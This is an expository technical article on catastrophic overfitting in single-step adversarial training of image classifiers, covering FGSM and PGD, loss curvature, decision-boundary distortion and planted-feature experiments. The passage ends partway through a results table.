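# Data-feature and decision-boundary explanations of catastrophic overfitting

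## What catastrophic overfitting is

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure in single-step adversarial training. Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand deliberately perturbed images by training it on them, and the single-step form saves compute by calculating each perturbation in one step. At first, the classifier also resists stronger attacks that take many steps. Then, often within one pass through the training data, its accuracy under the stronger attacks drops to almost zero, while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the failure in *Fast is better than free*.

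The best-known explanation for catastrophic overfitting is the curvature of the classifier's loss. A single-step attack assumes that the loss is linear around each image, so it fails to find an effective perturbation when the loss curves too sharply. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the decision boundary, the training images, or the information about labels that the perturbations contain.

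### Fragile features

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, usually invisible to a person, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced many such examples to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

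$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robust if some correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small perturbation can make it predict the wrong one. Suppose every cat photograph had a faint stripe pattern that shifted pixels by 3/255 of the brightness range, and every dog photograph had the inverse pattern. The stripes would predict the label perfectly, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255 could turn one pattern into the other without a person noticing either pattern.

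Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that real datasets contain such features by building a dataset with labels that look wrong. They took ordinary images, picked a new class for each, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and stored it under the new label. A network trained on these images still did well on the original, correctly labelled test set, so the tiny perturbations must have carried information that holds for real images. Not every adversarial example uses such features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights without using any feature of the data. A network's loss of robustness therefore doesn't by itself show that it has switched to non-robust features.

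### The training objective and three attacks

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training changes the objective to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the loss, and $\varepsilon$ for the budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. The allowed perturbations fill a cube, $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d$, with one dimension per pixel value. Finding the exact worst case inside that cube is computationally intractable for a neural network, so in practice an attack supplies an approximation.

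The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps of size $\alpha$ uphill on the loss:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta^t, y;\theta)\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ means clipping each coordinate back into the allowed range, and PGD-10 means ten steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step with the whole budget,

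$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta),$$

and RS-FGSM takes the one step from a random starting point $\eta$, drawn uniformly from the cube:

$$\delta_{\text{RS-FGSM}} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big).$$

Each PGD step needs its own gradient, so training against $N$-step PGD typically takes about $N$ times as long as ordinary training. FGSM needs one extra gradient per update, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues gave both methods the same engineering speed-ups and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Reaching 45% accuracy under PGD took 6 minutes with RS-FGSM training and 17 minutes with seven-step PGD training.

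### Why one step can be enough

FGSM is the optimal attack when the loss is linear in $\delta$, so that $\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \nabla_x\ell(x)^\top\delta$. Each pixel then contributes to the loss independently, so the best an attacker can do is move every pixel to its limit in the direction of its gradient sign. This is the FGSM step, and taking more steps would not increase the loss further.

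How far the real loss departs from this picture is a matter of curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measure it by the eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input pixels (not the weights). To second order,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla_x\ell(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

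and FGSM ignores the last term. An FGSM perturbation has squared length $d\varepsilon^2$, so the ignored term can be as large as $\tfrac12\lambda d\varepsilon^2$, with $\lambda$ the largest eigenvalue in absolute size. Doubling the budget quadruples it. One wrinkle is that many networks are piecewise linear, which makes the exact second derivatives of their outputs zero almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compare gradients a small but finite distance $h$ apart, using $Hz \approx (\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x))/h$ for a direction $z$.

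Their measurements show that when curvature is low, single-step FGSM is nearly as strong an attack as 20-step PGD. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 4/255, FGSM cut accuracy to 38.0% and 20-step PGD cut it to 0.2%. After some further training on adversarial examples, the curvature had dropped sharply, and accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

A second measure, gradient alignment, comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. It is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point $\eta$ away within the budget:

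$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\big].$$

A value near 1 means the loss is locally linear. A value near 0 means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about which direction increases the loss a short distance away. The measure ignores the length of the gradients, which suits FGSM because FGSM uses only their signs.

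### A typical collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reran plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. Accuracy on validation images under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network still withstood FGSM, so there was no sign of the collapse inside the training loop. In the three runs that Pan followed closely, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 of 100.

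Pan saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. In another run, with weights saved every 100 batches, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% between two consecutive checkpoints, while PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11%. Testing with a weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse entirely. Accuracy under PGD with only three small steps rose to 86% while PGD-10 accuracy was falling. Pan counts a collapse in the training logs when validation PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stays below 10% for three more, with FGSM accuracy above 30%.

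The word "overfitting" is slightly misleading here. An ordinary overfitted model does well on its training images and badly on new ones, whereas a collapsed network fails even on its training images when they are attacked with PGD. Wong and colleagues therefore detect the problem by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training data. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe the problem as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the training set.

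Catastrophic overfitting is easy to confuse with robust overfitting, which is a slower decline. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network against PGD on CIFAR-10. Its error on PGD-perturbed test images rose from 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, to 51.4% at the end of training. This decline appears under the same attack used in training, but only on test images. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with RS-FGSM and cut the step size to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting went away, but error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

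### How often current methods collapse

Six years of proposed fixes have made collapse rarer but have not ended it. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented 19 fast training methods and two PGD references. They ran each with three random seeds under a common training schedule on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a fast method called NuAT nearly matched the better PGD reference in less than half the training time. NuAT reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong ensemble of attacks, after 2,937 seconds, while the PGD reference reached 50.49% after 7,027 seconds. On CIFAR-100, though, NuAT reached only 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for the same reference.

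The benchmark's final scores understate catastrophic overfitting. For every run, it keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10, and it averages weights over training, which also delays or hides a collapse. Plain FGSM training, which reliably fails at this budget, therefore still scores 37.28% under AutoAttack. Signs of collapse remain in the spread between seeds. RS-FGSM scored 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, and ELLE, a method designed to keep the loss locally linear, scored 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce ELLE's numbers. Pan and Yao read such spreads as a sign of susceptibility to catastrophic overfitting.

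Pan counted collapsed runs more directly, using the training curves in the benchmark's released logs, and found 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. The benchmark includes 19 fast methods with three seeds each, or 57 runs per dataset, so nearly one in five runs collapsed on CIFAR-10.

### The explanations of 2020

Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ (or not at all, where the gradient is zero), so its perturbations are almost always at the corners of the allowed cube. Wong and colleagues suggested that a network trained only on these perturbations might learn to be robust at the corners and nowhere in between. Their results fitted this theory well. Plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, and starting from a random point raised that to 44.01%. Doubling the step size to 16/255, which forces the perturbations back onto the surface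 of the cube, returned the accuracy to 0.00%. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the resulting perturbations tended to lie between the centre of the cube and its surface, whereas for a healthy network they lay near the surface.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the corner conjecture. They ran PGD-10 training but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the cube before using it to train the network. If corners were the problem, this network should have collapsed, but over five seeds it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. So perturbations confined to corners are harmless if the attack picks good corners. The experiment does not explain why smaller perturbations break a collapsed network.

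Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. At the settings that Wong and colleagues recommended, the shortening is equivalent to using an FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with the smaller step scored 45.35% under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start. RS-FGSM still fell to 0% at a budget of 10/255, and Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that in a long run the random start only postponed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Perturbation length also can't fully explain the collapse, because a later method prevents it while using larger perturbations, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting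 can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*.

The lasting part of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account is the link to local linearity. In their FGSM run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero, and a penalty that kept alignment high prevented the collapse. This explains why the one-step attack stops working, but not what drives the weights into such a sharply curved region after about twenty epochs of normal training. Two years later, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that nobody had yet identified what makes the network so non-linear.

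## Decision-boundary distortion, 2020–2021

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) proposed that the sudden non-linearity arises because the training perturbation always has the same size. FGSM training uses only images moved by the full budget. If the loss were linear, a network that withstood the full step would also withstand every shorter step in the same direction. But the training objective does not enforce linearity, so the network can reach a low loss by classifying the fully perturbed image correctly while misclassifying images perturbed by less in the same direction. Kim and colleagues call this state decision-boundary distortion.

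### A margin that dips and recovers

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let $m(k)$ be the network's margin, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, at a fraction $k$ of the way from an image to its full FGSM perturbation. The network is right where $m$ is positive and wrong where it is negative. Suppose that for one image

$$m(k) = 1 - 6k + 6.5k^2.$$

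The network correctly classifies both the original image, where the margin is 1, and the fully perturbed image, where it is 1.5. The margin is negative between $k \approx 0.22$ and $k \approx 0.70$ and reaches its minimum of about $-0.38$ at $k \approx 0.46$. With a budget of 8/255, the full FGSM step therefore fails to fool the network, but a step of 2/255 succeeds because $m(0.25) \approx -0.09$.

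FGSM fails here because it uses only the slope at the image. That slope is $-6$, so a straight line would put the margin at $-5$ after the full step, but the squared term adds 6.5 and brings it back above zero. A multi-step attack such as PGD recomputes the slope after each step. If PGD moved along the same line in steps of a quarter of the budget, its first step would land at $k = 0.25$, where the network is already wrong. The margin is still falling there, so the second step would go on to $k = 0.5$. The margin is rising at that point, so the third step would turn back. The attack would then alternate between these two points, both of which the network misclassifies. This fits the earlier observation by Wong and colleagues that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tend to end up inside the allowed cube, not near its surface.

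To measure how common such images are, Kim and colleagues define two sets. The first, $S_D$, contains the images that some shorter step can break, and the second, $S_N$, contains the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the full step:

$$S_D = \{x : \exists\, k \in (0,1) \text{ with } f(x + k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell) \ne y\},$$

$$S_N = \{x : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell) = y\}.$$

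Here $f(x)$ is the label that the network predicts. The distortion $d$ is the share of $S_N$ that also belongs to $S_D$:

$$d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}.$$

The image in the example belongs to both sets. If $d = 0$, every image classified correctly after the full step is also classified correctly after all shorter steps. If $d = 1$, every such image is misclassified after at least one shorter step. In practice, Kim and colleagues test 100 points along each image's FGSM direction.

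Research on adversarial training with Frank-Wolfe attacks, a multi-step alternative to PGD, uses "distortion" differently, to mean the length of the perturbation an attack produces. That length falls during a collapse, whereas $d$ normally rises.

### Distortion during a collapse

Kim and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using RS-FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255. In epoch 71, after batch 240, accuracy under seven-step PGD on the training batches began to drop quickly, while distortion and accuracy under FGSM rose. The squared length of the loss gradient at the images peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, and the average PGD perturbation shrank, as expected if the network's weak points had moved closer to the images.

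The full run is better evidence than this one epoch, because the network collapsed twice. Distortion first appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD first fell sharply. Around epoch 45 the distortion vanished and the accuracy recovered. Shortly after epoch 70 the distortion returned and the accuracy fell again, and this time the network never recovered. Kim and colleagues also followed networks trained with two-step PGD and with TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. Those networks never showed distortion and reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD on the training batches.

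The random start in RS-FGSM doesn't remove the problem. When Kim and colleagues plotted the loss along the RS-FGSM direction for a few training and test images, most plots contained an interval where the model misclassified the image. Plain FGSM training collapsed more often than RS-FGSM training. In one plot for plain FGSM training, the attack direction passed through regions the model labeled airplane, automobile and truck.

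A separate check links distortion to local linearity. For a full-size FGSM perturbation $\delta$, a linear loss would rise by exactly $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1$, the budget times the summed absolute gradient. Kim and colleagues subtract this prediction from the actual change:

$$\gamma = \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1.$$

Averaged over all 50,000 training images, $\gamma$ turned negative when the network collapsed, so the full step raised the loss by much less than its slope predicted. In the example, if the loss is $-m$, the predicted change is a rise of 6, but the loss actually falls by 0.5. The gap of $-6.5$ is the squared term. A linear margin can't turn negative and then positive again, so distortion requires curvature. Curvature doesn't always cause distortion, though, because a margin can bend sharply without crossing zero.

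So far, the evidence shows only that distortion and collapse appeared and disappeared at the same time in these runs. Either could have caused the other, or something else could have caused both.

### Testing the points in between

Kim and colleagues then designed a fix that targets the proposed cause. It computes a perturbation $\delta$ with one FGSM step from a random start, as RS-FGSM does. It then runs the network on $c$ equally spaced points from $x + \delta/c$ to $x + \delta$ and trains on the first one the network misclassifies. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the method trains on that image instead, and if the network classifies every point correctly, the method trains on $x + \delta$. In the example, four test points would lead to training at $k = 0.25$ and two test points to training at $k = 0.5$. The method would miss an interval of misclassified points narrow enough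 to fit between two test points.

The tests add little computation because they need only forward passes through the network. A forward pass and a backward pass require about the same computation, so one training update with the fix takes the equivalent of about $c + 4$ passes, compared with 6 for two-step PGD. Although the fix uses more passes than two-step PGD when $c$ is above 2, it was still slightly faster in practice at $c = 4$ because the tests' forward passes need no stored gradients.

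The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, averaged over three seeds. PGD-50 here means PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training method | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Fix, $c = 2$ | 86.8 | 48.3 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 3.5 |
| Fix, $c = 3$ | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
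| Fix, $c = 4$ | 87.8 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 32.2 | 4.4 |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 83.9 | 44.3 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |
| TRADES | 85.3 | 50.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 15.1 |

The fix prevented the collapse for every value of $c$, even $c = 2$. It roughly matched the gradient-alignment penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion in about a quarter of the time. It is less impressive as a practical method, since two-step PGD took 4.5 hours and was more robust under both strong attacks. All the robust accuracies in the table are low for the field. Robust overfitting is a likely reason, because the fix reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD on training images but only about a third of that on test images.

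In the first row, the collapsed RS-FGSM network was, oddly, more accurate on attacked test images than on clean ones, which also fits the example. When Kim and colleagues applied FGSM only to the images that the network classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%, almost the same as on clean images. So FGSM turned almost none of the correct answers into wrong ones, and the extra ten points or so came from wrong answers that it corrected.

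On Tiny ImageNet, RS-FGSM training again ended with 0.0% accuracy under PGD-50. The fix reached 7.8% in 25.7 hours, and two-step PGD reached 10.3% in 27.7 hours.

### Is it just a smaller perturbation?

A simpler explanation for the fix's success is that it keeps the average perturbation small early in training. The network misclassifies almost every image at first, so the fix trains mostly on clean images, and the average perturbation grows only gradually. Smaller perturbations can prevent a collapse on their own. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks with plain FGSM at various step sizes and tested them at a budget of 8/255. With a step of 5/255, the network kept 36.38% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, but with a step of 6/255 it ended at 0.11%.

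Kim and colleagues tested whether the average perturbation size explained the fix's success. They trained a second network with RS-FGSM, setting the budget for every image in each epoch to the average size that the fix had used in that epoch. The second network still collapsed, so a suitable average size is not enough, and the fix must work because of how it picks a size for each image. The control doesn't show whether the benefit comes from varying the size or from always training on a real mistake, because whenever the fix shortens a perturbation, it does so to reach a point that the network currently gets wrong.

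The shorter perturbations also reduce robust accuracy when there is no collapse to prevent. Under a 30-epoch schedule that raises and then lowers the learning rate, RS-FGSM did not collapse and reached 45.5% accuracy under PGD-50. The fix reached only 39.1% with two test points and 37.8% with three. Kim and colleagues point out that the average perturbation never grew to the full budget in these short runs. Doubling the number of epochs raised the fix's accuracy to 40.2% and 39.5%, respectively.

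### Epsilon overfitting

Five years later, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) returned to the fixed perturbation size in *SORA*. They use the term "epsilon overfitting" for when a network handles perturbations of some sizes well and others badly. They attribute it to training perturbations that are large, fixed in size, and too similar to one another in size or direction. To show this overfitting, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and attacked them at other sizes.

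| Network and attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained (collapsed), under FGSM | 38.17 | 91.33 | 58.07 | 49.33 | 41.18 |
| FGSM-trained (collapsed), under PGD | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| PGD-10-trained, under FGSM | 70.87 | 64.14 | 50.86 | 40.66 | 31.47 |

Larger FGSM perturbations were always stronger attacks on the PGD-trained network, but the smallest perturbation in the table was the strongest attack on the collapsed network. This matches the pattern that Kim and colleagues described, although a different group trained the collapsed network here.

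The results only loosely support the idea, suggested by the name "epsilon overfitting", that the network memorises the perturbation size used in training. Accuracy was highest at 5/255, not near the training size of 8/255, although training with a larger budget moved the peak towards larger perturbations. In the main CIFAR-10 results of Teymourian and colleagues, FGSM-trained networks averaged 69.65% under FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy also fell when they moved images the opposite way along the FGSM direction, which should make them easier to classify. It stayed high at 2/255 but dropped sharply at 6/255. The measure $d$ would not detect this drop, because it covers only $k$ between 0 and 1.

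Teymourian and colleagues found the same shape on other data when they plotted loss surfaces for collapsed networks on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST. In all three cases, the loss had a bump close to the image and flattened out further along the FGSM direction. Networks trained without any attack also had uneven loss surfaces, but with no consistent shape.

Their training method, SORA (short for "second-order adaptive"), replaces the test points with an estimate of the best step size. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at the image, $p$ its sign, and $H$ the Hessian. Setting $\delta = \alpha p$ in the earlier second-order expansion turns the loss into a quadratic in the step size $\alpha$. If its curvature term is negative, the loss is highest at

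$$\alpha^* = -\frac{g^\top p}{p^\top H p}.$$

With $-m$ as the loss in the earlier example, the slope is 6 and the second derivative is $-13$, so the step is $6/13 \approx 0.46$ of the budget, where the margin is lowest. If the second derivative is positive, the loss keeps rising, so the method takes the largest allowed step.

Computing $H$ would take far too much computation, but the method needs only $p^\top H p$. It can get this by comparing the gradients at the start and end of the step, and training already runs a backward pass at both points. SORA averages this comparison over recent batches and applies the resulting step size to the next batch. It replaces the exact numerator with a small constant for stability. It caps the step size $\alpha^*$ at twice the budget, then draws a separate step for each pixel value uniformly between zero and $\alpha^*$, so the average step equals the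 budget when $\alpha^*$ is at the cap.

On CIFAR-10, SORA did no better than N-FGSM, a simpler method that starts FGSM from larger random noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. SORA reached 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, N-FGSM 43.95%, and PGD-10 training 46.15%. The difference between SORA and N-FGSM was much larger on PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. There SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%, while PGD-10 training reached 50.70%.

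These results support the idea that training at one fixed size is risky, but they differ on which part of the remedy matters. On CIFAR-10, the estimated step stayed at its cap except in a few early batches, so the adaptive part had little effect and the prevention must come mostly from the random variation. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random sampling of step sizes barely changed it (45.35%).

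### Size, direction and variety

Kim and colleagues conclude that the problem with single-step training is the fixed size of the perturbation, not its direction. A concurrent result from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli contradicts the claim about direction. They computed RS-FGSM perturbations with a reduced step, which leaves them closer to the random starting direction and further from the gradient sign, then scaled each one up to the Euclidean length of the full FGSM perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, training on these perturbations avoided collapse for steps of up to three quarters of the budget, and the best of these networks finished with 36.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Plain FGSM, with perturbations of the same length, finished at 0%.

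A fixed overall length need not cause a collapse if the direction is random enough. This is easier to reconcile with the wording of Teymourian and colleagues, who blame a lack of variety in size or direction, because a random start changes the direction every time.

But the variety of the perturbations doesn't by itself explain when a network collapses. RS-FGSM computes the gradient at a random starting point and adds the step to that same point. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli still added the step to the starting point, but computed the gradient at a different point, a mixture of the starting point and a second, independent random point. They measured variety as one minus the cosine between two perturbations drawn for the same image. Before any collapse, variety was almost the same for every mixture, yet the network collapsed earlier when the second point contributed more to the mixture.

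Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also confirmed that training perturbations don't have to cover the whole allowed cube. When they limited each pixel's change to four possible values, the best checkpoint reached 42.72% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 42.69% for ordinary RS-FGSM.

### A collapse without a new boundary

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tried a one-step attack that adjusts its size to each image, which should be safe if the fixed step size were the root of the problem. They based it on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. DeepFool treats the network as linear, calculates the distance to the decision boundary under that assumption, moves there, and repeats until the answer changes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network using only the first iteration, plus a 2% overshoot. In the margin example, the first step would be the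 margin divided by the slope, or about 0.17 of the budget.

Training with this attack also collapsed at a budget of 8/255, though more slowly than FGSM training. Accuracy under PGD-10 started to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, whereas the FGSM run collapsed almost within a single epoch. At 6/255, the DeepFool network stayed robust. Adding a random start prevented collapse up to 16/255, but robust accuracy was lower than with other methods.

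Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the two collapsed networks had different decision boundaries. They drew slices through the decision regions around individual images and measured accuracy at different fractions of each perturbation. In the FGSM-trained network, a new decision boundary had formed along the attack direction, and perturbations of about 20% of the full length lowered accuracy the most. The DeepFool-trained network had no such boundary, and longer perturbations lowered accuracy more than shorter ones along both the DeepFool and FGSM directions.

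After the collapse, the one-step attack in the DeepFool network failed because its perturbations became too short to reach the boundary, even though the boundary had moved closer to the images. The loss gradient at the images also grew, which would explain the shorter perturbations. The attack estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the slope, so a steeper slope gives a shorter step. If the slope then flattens out beyond the image, the step doesn't reach the boundary. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli don't test this explanation, and they leave open why the two kinds of training produce such different boundaries.

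### The order of events

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also followed an FGSM collapse batch by batch. They resumed training from epoch 12, just before the collapse, and ran four epochs of 196 batches each. At regular intervals, they tested the network with FGSM perturbations of 20%, 60% and 100% of full length. They also ran the complete DeepFool attack to find the distance from each image to the nearest boundary.

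| Batches | Accuracy under PGD-10 | FGSM perturbations | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Stays high | Longer ones are stronger | Far from the image |
| 140–392 | Falls to zero | All three lengths are about equally ineffective | Moves closer |
| 392–784 | Stays at zero | The 20% length becomes the strongest | Stays close |

The middle stage is a problem for the distortion account. Robustness to PGD disappeared during these batches, but short FGSM perturbations weren't yet especially damaging. Slices at batches 240 and 360 show an image for which no perturbation along the FGSM direction fools the model. PGD could still succeed because it recomputes the gradient after each step and can leave the FGSM line. The nearby boundary was in some other direction. The new boundary appeared along the FGSM direction only after batch 392, when PGD accuracy was already zero. The large rise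 in gradient length also happened in this last stage.

Kim and colleagues saw distortion rise as PGD accuracy fell, so the delay may not always occur. Their run used a random start and collapsed at epoch 71, when the learning rate was far lower than in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run.

These experiments suggest that $d$ can miss a collapse, because it counts only failures along the FGSM direction. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli did not compute $d$, but it should be low in the middle stage of their FGSM run, where no step along that direction fools the network, and in the DeepFool-trained network, where longer steps remain stronger than shorter ones.

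In their appendix, Kim and colleagues report that a network trained on Tiny ImageNet with the gradient-alignment penalty at its usual strength collapsed at epoch 67 with clear distortion. By epoch 89, the distortion had returned to 0%, but accuracy under seven-step PGD was still close to zero. They suggest that the penalty had straightened the loss again but the network remained in a bad local minimum. With a penalty ten times as strong, no distortion appeared, although the network's PGD accuracy on its training images never came near 100%.

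Distortion is therefore not necessary for catastrophic overfitting, and it isn't clearly the first step towards it. In runs by Teymourian and colleagues, the loss curved before the wrong predictions appeared. A few batches before a collapse, they found a curved region in the loss between an image and its perturbed version where the network still classified correctly. Gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

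A broader version of the account would still be consistent with the DeepFool result. FGSM training and one-step DeepFool training both use a single point per image and leave the rest of the line along the attack direction unchecked. With FGSM, the new boundary forms in the unchecked part before the training point, whereas with one-step DeepFool, longer perturbations beyond the training point still fool the network. On this reading, a fixed perturbation size determines where along that line the weakness appears but does not cause the vulnerability.

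## Inducing collapse with planted features, 2022–2023

During a collapse, the loss surface, the decision boundary and the strength of the attack can all change within a few hundred batches, which makes the cause hard to identify. In *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) argued that observation alone could not separate these factors. They instead tried to make a network collapse under settings where it normally stays robust by changing only the data.

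Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspected that collapse depends on how two kinds of feature interact during training. Some features are easy to learn but fragile, and others are harder to learn but necessary for robustness. Nobody knows how to sort the features of ordinary photographs into these groups, so they couldn't test the idea by removing one group. Instead, they added an easy, fragile feature to every image and controlled its strength. Every image keeps its true label, unlike in the relabelled dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues published a longer version of the work in a journal in July 2023.

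### One pattern per class

An image $x$ with label $y$ becomes

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y),$$

where $v(y)$ is a fixed pattern for class $y$ and $\beta$ is its strength. Every cat photograph receives the same pattern, and every dog photograph receives a different one. The test images normally receive patterns too, so a network that has learned to recognise them can use them at test time.

Each pattern contains only the values $+1$ and $-1$, so planting it raises some pixel values by $\beta$ and lowers all the others by $\beta$. The strength $\beta$ is therefore directly comparable with the attacker's budget. For a pattern of strength 8/255, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can cancel it exactly, while one with a budget of 4/255 can only halve it.

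The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. On a 32-by-32 image, the wave with vertical frequency $j$ and horizontal frequency $k$ has the following value at row $r$ and column $s$, counting from zero:

$$c_{jk}(r,s) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi j(2r+1)}{64}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k(2s+1)}{64}\Big).$$

The pattern is the sign of this wave. For example, with $j=0$ and $k=1$, the left half is $+1$ and the right half is $-1$. Planting this pattern in a plain grey image at a strength of 8/255 would make the left half 16/255 brighter than the right.

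Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose low frequencies, which produce large blocks, because natural photographs also vary mostly at low frequencies. The planted patterns therefore overlap with what is already in the images. They are also easy to see, which helps when checking whether an attack has targeted them.

### Three regimes

In their main experiments, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They used plain FGSM for 30 epochs with the fast schedule from Wong and colleagues, in which the learning rate rises and then falls. They tried budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, each with a range of pattern strengths up to about 25/255, and tested each network at the budget used to train it. They measured robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, so an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the attack fails from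 all ten starting points. They averaged each result over three seeds.

This training stays robust at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255 on unmodified images, but with planted patterns the outcome at those budgets depends on $\beta$.

| Pattern strength | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
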